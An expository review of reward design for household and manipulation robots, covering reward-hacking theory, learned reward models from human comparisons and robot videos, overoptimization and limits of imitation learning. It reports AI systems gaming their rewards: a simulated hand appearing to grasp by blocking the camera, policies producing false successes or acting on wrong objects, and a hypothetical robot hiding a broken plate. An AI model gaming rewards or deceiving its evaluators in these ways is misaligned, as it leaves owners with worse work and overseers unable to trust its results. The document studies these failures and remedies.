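An incomplete reward can be unhackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot has a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently,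 there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and does not give them all the same value.

The result reverses when the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random. An unhackable proxy must then either give every policy the same value or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. To see why in a simplified case, suppose that the two rewards agree on the best and worst policies, and score every policy from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. Some policy gets 70 from the true reward but only 50 from the proxy. A robot that tosses a weighted coin before it starts work, so that it follows the best policy 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time, averages 60 on both rewards. The proxy ranks this robot above the original policy, by 60 to 50, but the true reward ranks it below, by 60 to 70. Such reversals are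 impossible only if the two scores agree on every policy. Considering only policies that do almost as well as possible on the proxy does not help, because the theorem covers them too.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. A single reversal makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if it is slight and training is unlikely to find it. The definition even counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, which are not a practical concern. The theorem covers finite environments with Markov rewards. It shows that a designer cannot get a general guarantee from an incomplete score, but not how often training on such a score goes wrong.

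Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A team that stopped training before the collapse would have concluded that its proxy was fine. However, Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed, with some care, to avoid reward hacking in practice.

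Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify conditions under which optimising an incomplete score always leads to a bad outcome. In their model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all of them from growing at once. The designer gives the robot a score that rises with some of these attributes and omits the rest. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise a scored attribute.

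The paper's worked example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources mean that the attributes' squares cannot add up to more than 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total of 16. Optimisation at first raises the true value, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are 5. But the score is only 10 at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the others are 0. The score and the true value are then both about 14.1, so the true value is lower than it was at the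 start.

The main theorem is stronger. Under its conditions, the robot eventually pushes true value below any given level, however low. The first condition is that trade-offs get steadily worse, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for people. The second is that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains, and the third is that the robot never stops optimising. The result does not depend on which algorithm the robot uses.

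A kitchen meets these conditions only in part. Care takes time, so a robot whose score leaves out care can keep getting faster by being less careful. But a better grip may let it carry plates faster and also break fewer of them, and for a while training would improve both the proxy and the true result. The claim that stronger training makes omissions matter more is therefore correct where the omitted thing conflicts with the score, and often only after an early period in which everything improves.

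Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute the score ignores exactly as it found it, so that any gain on a suitable score is a real gain. This is hard because the designer has no list of those attributes. The second is for a person to update the score regularly so that it always covers whatever matters most at the time. They prove that this improves matters at every step, provided that the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people can react. In simulated self-play, the designer usually sets the score first, and the policy then practises for simulated decades before anyone sees the result. Developers could pause to inspect the policy and revise the score, but each pause would lose some of the speed that makes simulation attractive.

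### What goes missing with the demonstrations

Suppose the slow policy in the dish example came from recordings of a person who cleared 20 dishes and broke none. Nobody would have had to set a penalty for breaking a plate, because the person was careful without being told. Behaviour cloning would have copied both the care and the slowness.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this comparison into its definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward for that policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. If the careful person is the base, the fast robot is hacking its reward, because its true reward of 150 is lower than the person's 200. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this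 definition is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. The definition is also closer to what a customer would ask, whether the robot does the job worse than the person did.

The definition helps explain why a designer might trust a bad proxy. Counting dishes looks like a sensible measure because careful people rarely throw plates into a cupboard, so someone who clears more dishes has usually done a better job. A robot that learns by trial and error has no such habit of care, and training can lead it into behaviour that the recordings never included, where a higher count no longer means a better job.

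Skalse and colleagues name imitation learning as one possible alternative to maximising a reward. But developers can also combine demonstrations with self-play, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo Master. Starting from human examples does not guarantee that the robot will keep to the unspoken limits, because later training can change any habit that lowers its reward. If handling plates gently lowers the count it is rewarded for, the robot will gradually stop doing it.

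Developers can preserve the unspoken limits by penalising the policy for departing from what people did. Like behaviour cloning, this also discourages improvements, such as a safer grip than any person uses. A smaller penalty allows more improvement but protects the limits less. Demonstrations are also an incomplete record of the limits. If no child left homework on the worktop during recording, the demonstrations contain nothing about homework.

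### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, propose a way to obtain rewards for open-ended tasks. They concede that earlier reinforcement learning worked in simulators with a single, precisely defined reward but did not carry over to real problems with many seemingly ill-defined ones. They blame how developers have tried to supply the missing reward, by asking people whether an action looks good before anyone knows what it leads to. A system trained on such judgements cannot discover a strategy that the judges fail to appreciate.

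Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action in the world. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports whether it tasted good is supplying a grounded reward, whereas an expert who grades the recipe after reading it is prejudging the result. They argue that such signals are plentiful, and list costs, error rates, exam results, energy consumption and heart rate among many others.

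They recognise that maximising any one of these would not produce a system that does what people ask. They suggest a reward model that takes in the system's interactions with the user and its surroundings. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward model might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and developers use these reports to adjust how the model combines the signals. The system practises extensively at the lower level of learning to improve the measured signals, while a small amount of human feedback at the upper level corrects the choice of signals.

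For a kitchen robot, the signals could include dishes put away, breakages and minutes taken. If the owner reports the next day that she could not find the salt, the network can start to give weight to where the robot puts things. This improves on a fixed count of dishes and resembles the regular updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. But measuring a consequence does not by itself solve the problem of omissions, because the number of dishes cleared is already a grounded signal and was still the wrong one to maximise. The correction depends on the owner noticing the fault, connecting it with the robot and reporting it.

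The proposal is also hard to combine with self-play in a simulator. A simulated kitchen can include breakable plates, but it has no owner who will look for the salt tomorrow. Developers would have to write or train a model of the owner, and the robot would practise against that model's estimate of the owner's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton mostly have in mind systems that learn from long streams of real-world experience, where there are owners but practice is much slower.

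Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the proposal leaves unsolved the technical alignment problem, the problem of building a system that reliably pursues what its makers intend. For example, the satisfaction report is another proxy, and a robot can raise the reported satisfaction by tidying well or by hiding the broken plate at the back of the cupboard. Training on the report favours both equally until the owner finds the plate, and a more capable system would be better at keeping it hidden.

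Byrnes expects developers to fix the obvious lying and cheating of present language models by ordinary debugging, noticing the fault and changing the training. He is concerned about future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning and keep learning in use, the kind Silver and Sutton want to build. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that the future AI he expects will be egregiously misaligned and will scheme unless there is a conceptual breakthrough. He has suggested studying human social instincts as a model for better rewards, though he does not offer this as a finished plan.

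One answer to Byrnes is that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because a system that exploits flaws in its rewards will never become very capable. If so, developers will have the tools to control such systems by the time they build them. The reply is that developers may fix the problem in every situation they test and still see it return in situations they did not think of. Manufacturers of household robots, for example, would probably fix a robot that breaks plates because customers would soon complain, but a fault that owners rarely notice could remain for years. Silver and Sutton do not seem to have published a direct answer to Byrnes.

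Silver has since left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government body that has invested in the company, describes the company's aim as systems that learn beyond the limits of human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investment firm Sequoia's announcement, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would acquire all its knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills and without pre-training.

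It is less clear how Ineffable plans to choose the rewards. The choice matters more for a superlearner trained without human data than for Skild AI's robot, which at least began with human movements. The superlearner would have to learn from its rewards and surroundings that people don't want their plates broken.

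## The view that a score can be learned from people

Most people could watch a robot tidy a kitchen and say whether it did a good job, even though nobody could list every rule for doing it. Supporters of the third view want to train a reward model on such judgements and let the robot practise with the model's output as its score.

The approach could also let a robot exceed the skill of the people it learns from, because people can judge performances that they could not give, as the operators did with the plate of tomatoes. A policy trained on their judgements would be limited by how well they can tell good attempts from bad ones, not by how well they can drive the robot.

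People also notice faults they did not anticipate. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview with two researchers from Physical Intelligence, Tobi Springenberg describes a robot that learned to make espresso from demonstrations. The demonstrators had wanted to make sure the ground coffee was flat, and the robot pressed down on it so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. The team could see that this was too much without a written limit on force. After training on human corrections from about 30 to 50 attempts, the robot pressed gently. The corrections were new demonstrations rather than scores, but they depended on the same ability to recognise a fault on sight.

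### Learning a score from comparisons

Engineers could ask people to mark a robot's attempts out of ten, but two people may give the same attempt different marks. Asking them to compare attempts instead avoids this problem. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people often judge things relative to each other rather than on an absolute scale.

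The standard method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the numbers for clip A add up to r_A. The method assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

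If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the model to assign high probabilities to the choices people made. Suppose the model gives a total score of 2 to a clip in which the robot puts a glass down hard, and 1 to a clip in which it puts the glass down gently. It predicts that a person will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. If the person picks the gentle clip, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.3, and training raises the gentle clip's total and lowers the other. After many such choices, the model may give high scores to gentle handling in general, although nobody has defined "gentle".

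The predictions depend only on the difference between the totals. Adding 10 to every total leaves the predictions unchanged, so comparisons show which clip is better but not whether either is good enough.

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time: the policy practised to earn reward from a reward model, people compared clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on their comparisons. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. People can recognise a backflip even though they would struggle to demonstrate one with that body.

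### Reward models that judge robot videos

Christiano and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each task. A household robot would need a model that also works on chores for which nobody has compared clips. Researchers have therefore built general reward models, which take a video and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" and output a score. Most start from a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text. Some are success detectors, which only classify whether the robot finished the task. Others estimate progress, so that a robot holding the mug over the sink scores higher than one that has not found the mug.

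*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of score on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, but those trained on a learned success detector did significantly worse.

A reward model needs examples of failure to learn to recognise it, but most robot datasets consist of people doing tasks properly. Lee and colleagues manufacture failures from these successes. They might pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, before the task is finished. Other AI models write and check the labels on a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Together with real failures that people had graded, this gave 45,072 training examples. Leaving out the manufactured failures raised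 the average error of the smaller of their two models from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

For the test, people checked the scores of 2,831 videos whose task descriptions did not appear in the training data. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, the best result among 22 models. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, came close with 0.69. The RoboReward model's error varied a lot, and was 1.39 points on videos of one two-armed robot.

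Liang and colleagues trained their model, Robometer, on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including failures that nobody had scored. Halfway through a successful recording, the model should output 0.5. This rule makes no sense for a failure, so the model instead learns to rank a success at a task above a failed attempt at it. Liang and colleagues create more comparisons by pairing videos with the wrong instructions and by playing parts of successful videos backwards, as was done for an earlier reward model, ReWiND. A program generates all these comparisons, so people do not have to make them.

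Robometer was tested on 976 new recordings from three institutions. It had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which means about 82% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.47 and 0.50. A version of Robometer that learned only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons produced most of the gain, raising the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

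A score that agrees with people is useful only if it helps a robot learn. Lee and colleagues gave a robot arm a policy that rarely succeeded at two tasks, then improved it by reinforcement learning with three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (Google's robotics model) | 10% | 45% |
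| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The robot improved a great deal using the learned score, but a person's judgement was still better. In separate simulated experiments, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it.

Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with another robot arm. With Robometer as the reward, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. With the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the full score when the robot picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, the robot reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. A vision-language model divided this task into stages, and Robometer was used to determine when each stage was complete. Some other reward models for long tasks, such as SARM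 (2025), need people to label the stages.

A version of Robometer also worked in a simulator. Using its scores, policies learned two unfamiliar tasks with a quarter to half of the practice they needed when rewarded only for success. This is some evidence that a learned score could guide practice in a virtual kitchen.

### How RECAP uses success labels

Physical Intelligence asks people for less information but has them judge every attempt. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP, a method for improving a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. The robot attempts a task and people label it a success or a failure. An expert can also take over partway through to correct a mistake.

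The labels determine the reward. Each step subtracts 1 point, and a failed ending subtracts a further large, fixed amount. A success in 300 steps therefore scores −300 and a success in 200 steps scores −200, so the reward favors speed as well as reliability.

To work out which movements helped, Amin and colleagues train a second network, called a value function, on all the labelled attempts. It looks at the current camera images and predicts the reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action compares this prediction V with the prediction N steps later:

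A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps when the robot starts to pull a shirt flat. If it predicts 320 more after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, and the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectation. If the shirt has bunched up and the prediction is 390 instead, the advantage is −40.

The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad. Each action is paired with a short text, "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" if not. Experts' corrections always get the positive text. The policy learns what kind of action goes with each text, and engineers give it the positive one when the robot is at work. They can repeat the process with new attempts and labels each time.

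Amin and colleagues compared the model before and after practice. On making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. On folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded most of the time, completions per hour rose by about 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no corrections from experts. The robot assembled cardboard boxes more slowly after the first round, but at twice the original rate after the second. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at every task except varied laundry.

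Another experiment tested whether people could remove a particular fault by changing which attempts they accepted. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the raters counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, without anyone having to write a formula for where the collar should be.

RECAP is good evidence that a small amount of human judgement can improve a robot on chores that nobody has written a full score for. The experiments compare the robot with its own earlier versions, so they do not yet show that it exceeds human skill. Karol Hausman, one of the company's founders, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that even simple robots have not reached the level of a human operator.

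### When a policy trains against the learned score

People can label a few hundred attempts at folding a shirt, but not the 140 simulated years that Skild AI's robot spent playing football. At that scale, nearly all the rewards would have to come from a reward model. Even if the model scores most attempts correctly, training pushes the policy towards the ones it scores too highly.

OpenAI described an early case in *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), its blog post about the work by Christiano and colleagues. People judged clips of a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. More accurate predictions of people's judgements would not have helped, because the judgements were wrong. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

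Automatic graders still have trouble with depth. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to answer yes-or-no questions about robot videos, such as whether the robot had grasped the marker. The grader agreed with people on 90.7% of 1,454 questions, but the right answer was usually no, and its other published error rates imply that answering no every time would have given about 82% agreement. When the grader answered yes, people agreed only two-thirds of the time. Its mistakes tended to give the robot too much credit, especially when an object was hidden or it was unclear whether the robot was touching it.

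Sandhu and colleagues use this grader to rank finished policies, and the ranking barely changed when people corrected the grader's answers. Such errors matter more in training, because if a reward model counts one false success for every two real ones, the policy can raise its score by producing more of either.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this problem grows in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its scores. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation went on, the large model's score for a policy rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

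They expressed the pattern in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy's behaviour has moved from where it started. When the policy simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score, the true score is approximately

R(d) = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning, it is approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. If α is 1 and β is 0.1 in the first formula, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and has lost all of its gain when d is 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. The constants do not apply to robots, but the rise and fall in the true score resembles what Pan and colleagues saw with hand-written rewards.

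In robotics, the true score sometimes does not rise at all. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained to assemble a nut using only a vision-language model's scores. The predicted reward increased during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model's scores often indicated success before the nut was in place, and the policy learned to produce these false successes.

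*CriticHack* (2026) describes a subtler failure. Engineers usually trust a reward model if it can tell successes from failures and if the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. Robometer passed both checks, and a policy fine-tuned with its scores to open a drawer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points. But the policy had also learned to act on the wrong object. The same thing happened with the larger RoboReward model and on a physical robot.

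This happens because the reward model scores some failures higher than others. If acting on the wrong object scores lower than success but higher than doing nothing, training replaces some idle attempts with successes and others with wrong-object attempts. Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer on mismatched instructions partly to prevent such mistakes. This made it better than its rivals at spotting the wrong object, but training on its scores still made the error more common.

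*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that vision-language reward models can give the same robot movements contradictory scores when someone rephrases the instruction.

All of this involved far less practice than self-play. The longest run with Robometer on a single-stage task took 45 minutes, less than a millionth of the 140 years of simulated self-play. A learned score that works for 45 minutes may have errors that training would expose only in the second simulated year.

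### Fresh labels, uncertainty penalties and limits on drift

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons early in training, the policy could learn strange behaviour. In the video game Pong, for example, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Asking about recent behaviour lets people mark down a trick soon after it appears. In RECAP, people likewise label new attempts in every round, and the value function trains on those labels.

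Collecting fresh labels takes time, however. Even one ten-thousandth of 140 years of simulated practice is about five days of video. People would need to spend that viewing time on the clips where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

Engineers can look for those clips by training several reward models on the same judgements and checking where they disagree. They can also subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward. Suppose three models all give a real grasp 7 points, but give a false grasp 12, 9 and 3. The false grasp has the higher average, 8 to 7. The standard deviation of its scores is about 3.7, so subtracting half of that leaves about 6.1, which is below the real grasp's 7.

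The penalty does not reduce errors that all the models share. If people mistook false grasps for real ones, every model would learn the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to penalise. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking in language models but did not eliminate it, because the models often made similar errors.

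Another remedy is to limit how far the policy can drift from its starting behaviour, where the reward model is usually more reliable. Engineers subtract β times a measure of drift from the reward, so a large β keeps the policy close to where it started. Amin and colleagues give the standard solution, in which the best new policy multiplies the old probability of each action by exp(A/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

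In an example with invented numbers, a reward model gives 0.9 for opening the drawer, 0.6 for acting on the wrong object and 0.1 for doing nothing. If the robot chooses between these outcomes directly, the formula gives the following results.

| Outcome | Starting policy | β = 2 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 20% | 26% | 53% | 95% |
| Acts on the wrong object | 20% | 22% | 25% | 5% |
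| Does nothing | 60% | 52% | 22% | under 1% |

A strict limit prevents most of the harm but also most of the improvement. At β = 0.4 the robot succeeds much more often, but it also acts on the wrong object more often. That error becomes rare at β = 0.1 only because success has the highest score and is always available. If the model scored wrong-object attempts at 0.95 instead, loosening the limit would make them the most common outcome.

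If the starting policy came from demonstrations, limiting how far training moves the policy from its start also keeps the robot close to human skill. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for this drift during reinforcement learning gave no measurable improvement in true score at a given distance from the start, and that it worked much like stopping training early. RECAP limits drift differently, by restarting from the same pre-trained model in each round instead of continuing from the last version.

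Checks designed for a particular error may reduce improvement less. The explanation in *CriticHack* depends only on how the reward model scores the starting policy's attempts, so engineers can test for the problem before they train anything. The researchers also found a repair that needs no new labels. They edit each video to put any object the instruction does not mention back in its original place, then score the attempt again. A robot that moved the wrong object then gets no credit for moving it. This stopped the error from growing on both tasks they tried and on the physical robot, but it works only for errors that involve moving the wrong object.

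For other faults, engineers can at least measure the effects of training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of language models that take images as input, tracks the gap between the learned and true rewards and how often failures newly receive reward. Both measures require a trustworthy way to tell what happened, which usually means asking people again.

### When people can no longer judge

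If speed is the only problem, human judges can watch a video in slow motion. Automatic graders may miss more. Robometer processes eight frames at a time, however long the attempt has lasted, while the robot in the RECAP experiments receives 50 commands a second. A brief collision could easily fall between two frames. Liang and colleagues say that Robometer cannot detect contact forces or how secure a grip is, so it may miss a problem until the effects are visible. Force sensors would help if somebody realised that force was important for the task.

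People may also fail to see why an unfamiliar movement is good. A judge who compares techniques might mark down a better way of folding a shirt because it looks clumsy. RECAP largely avoids this problem because its raters judge the finished attempt. They only have to recognise a well-folded shirt, and the value function learns which movements tend to lead to one. It can also detect problems before people do. Springenberg says the value estimate sometimes dropped 30 to 40 steps before the robot failed to insert part of the coffee machine, when he could not yet see anything wrong in the video.

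Judging results works when people can check them. Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, but few people could tell from a video whether a robot has wired a house safely, and a weak joint in a staircase might not show for years. If judges cannot tell two staircases apart, they will choose each about half the time. The comparison formula then gives both the same score, so training does not favor the stronger one. If judges consistently prefer the one that looks neater, the policy will learn to make staircases look neat.

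Engineers could load-test the staircase or wait for reports from its users, which would give them the measured consequences that Silver and Sutton recommend. Some researchers would instead have AI systems help the judges, for example by debating whether work has hidden faults. With either method, people would no longer have to spot the weak joint themselves, but they would have to decide which tests or arguments to trust.

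## Whether imitation is limited to human skill

The case for self-play depends partly on the claim that imitation limits robots to human skill. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) says this limit applies to training that only copies demonstrations. *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025), an essay on the same project, concludes that superhuman robots must go beyond imitation. In practice, policies trained by imitation often don't reach the demonstrator's level.

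### How small errors add up

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on how much covariate shift, the drift into states that the demonstrations never covered, can worsen a copied policy's performance. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the policy departs from the demonstrator's action in a fraction ε of the states the demonstrator visits. On average, the policy's total penalty is then at most about T²ε higher than the demonstrator's.

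A better bound, which grows only with Tε, holds if an expert also corrects the policy in the states it reaches by itself, and if the policy can always recover from a wrong action with little loss. With an error rate ε of 0.01 over T = 100 steps, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 1. The loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so the T²ε bound allows the policy to fail completely, while the Tε bound allows a loss of about one step.

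These are upper bounds, and most policies do better, but the losses can be large. For example, a robot that has a 1% chance of dropping a tray at each step and cannot pick it up again would drop it in 63% of 100-step attempts and lose 37 steps on average. If the task were twice as long, it would lose 114 steps, about three times as many. A robot that recovers at once would lose an average of one step in the shorter task and two in the longer one.

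Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying can be less fragile than the older bound suggests. They analysed behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for assigning low probability to the demonstrator's action. For a given number of demonstrations, their bound on the gap between copy and demonstrator grows with T instead of T², even without expert corrections. If the reward for the whole task has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for success, the bound does not depend on T at all. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen as the task got longer.

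This result requires a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state. For demonstrators whose choices vary, as people's do, Foster and colleagues prove that the gap can still grow with T² in the worst case. They also assume that the policy can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. A robot's policy may be unable to do this if the demonstrator relied on something the robot's sensors don't record, such as the feel of a plug entering a socket.

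More demonstrations often help. In *FOMI* (2026), a study of tasks that involve pressing on objects, average success rose from 42% with 25 demonstrations per task to 59% with 50 and 78% with 100. But in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a robot trained to flip an object in a pan succeeded 47% of the time after 20 demonstrations and 46% after 200.

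The bounds only limit how much worse a copy can be than the person it copies. They explain why it may fall short, but they don't prove that it can never do better.

### Averaging out different people's mistakes

A policy that reproduces its sources exactly cannot outperform the best of them on average. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a single choice. If a model picks each chess move as often as the players in its training data did, its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's.

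Engineers can avoid this limit by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players make the good move and 10% make each of six different blunders. The model plays the good move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and nearly every time near 0, because no single blunder is as common. But if the other 60% of players all make the same blunder, a model with a temperature near 0 makes that blunder nearly every time.

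Zhang and colleagues tested whether imitation is limited to human skill by training networks to predict moves in chess games from Lichess. They limited each network's training data to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near 0, the 1000 and 1300 networks played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had copied. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions in which lowering the temperature made a large difference.

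The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They also found that the stronger group's moves varied less, which left fewer differing mistakes to average out. They say their results show that a model can remove errors, but are not evidence that it can find solutions beyond human experts. This fits the Go results, in which a network trained on experts' games lost to AlphaGo Zero although it predicted human moves better.

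A model can perform well by imitating poor sources if their mistakes are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on text by simulated experts. Each expert knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and gave random wrong answers for the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

Robot demonstrations are harder to average. If half the operators reach around a glass on the left and half on the right, a policy that takes the mean of their movements hits the glass. To avoid it, a policy has to represent both routes and choose one. Averaging also can't remove a fault that all the operators share. If they all slow down before touching a plate because they can't feel it, a policy that averages their actions or picks the most common one will slow down too.

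### Combining strengths and inferring the goal

A policy can also outperform its human demonstrators by learning different parts of a task from different people. Suppose Ann picks up a cup successfully 90% of the time and pours from it successfully 60% of the time, while Ben's rates are reversed. Each completes the whole task 54% of the time. A policy that picked up the cup like Ann and poured like Ben would complete it 81% of the time.

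According to Abreu and colleagues, this kind of gain requires people to supply more of the data in the situations they handle better. If Ann and Ben both record each stage equally often and the policy reproduces the mixture, it succeeds at each stage 75% of the time and completes the task 56% of the time, hardly better than either of them. In a physical task, Ann must also leave the cup in a position where Ben's way of pouring works.

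Robots can also learn which parts of a recording are worth copying. *ROVE* (2026) uses a value function to estimate how good the recorded actions are, and trains a humanoid to favour the better ones. This produced better behaviour than copying all the recordings equally. Unlike plain copying, however, the method requires some measure of success.

People can supply that measure by ranking the demonstrations, as Brown and colleagues proposed in 2019. The ranking is used to train a reward model, much as comparisons between video clips are, and the robot then practises to raise the score the model gives it. For example, if three demonstrated pours spill 10, 20 and 30 drops of water, and people rank them in that order from best to worst, the model may learn that spilling less is better. It would then give its highest score to a pour that spills nothing, even though nobody demonstrated one.

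This works only if the ranking is mostly right and the quality that distinguishes the better recordings is still desirable when the robot takes it further than the best recording does. If the careful pours in the example were also the slow ones, the model might learn that slower is better, and the robot could then raise its score by pouring ever more slowly. The recordings would fit a preference for either care or slowness, so somebody would have to notice the problem or add a recording of a fast, clean pour.

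### The limits of remote control

*DemoSpeedup* (2025) says that remote-control demonstrations are slow mainly because operators have an obstructed view and no sense of touch. It also notes that researchers commonly speed up their videos of imitation-trained policies by 2 to 10 times.

The recording method can matter more than the person's skill. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten people recorded five tasks with three interfaces, spending the same amount of time on each. They produced 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm directly, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. Nobody could type on a keyboard with AnyTeleop, because the robot responded too late for a quick press and release and often registered the same key several times. A policy trained on the AnyTeleop recordings would have had no successful typing to learn from, even though people can type.

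Some movements are easy for a robot but difficult for a person to demonstrate. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) give the examples of holding an exact orientation and turning a wrist joint through several full revolutions. They let operators trigger such movements as ready-made routines, which the policy can learn to trigger too. When they added routines to existing human demonstrations in a simulator, the success rate for inserting a peg rose from 37% to 53% without the operator becoming any more skilled.

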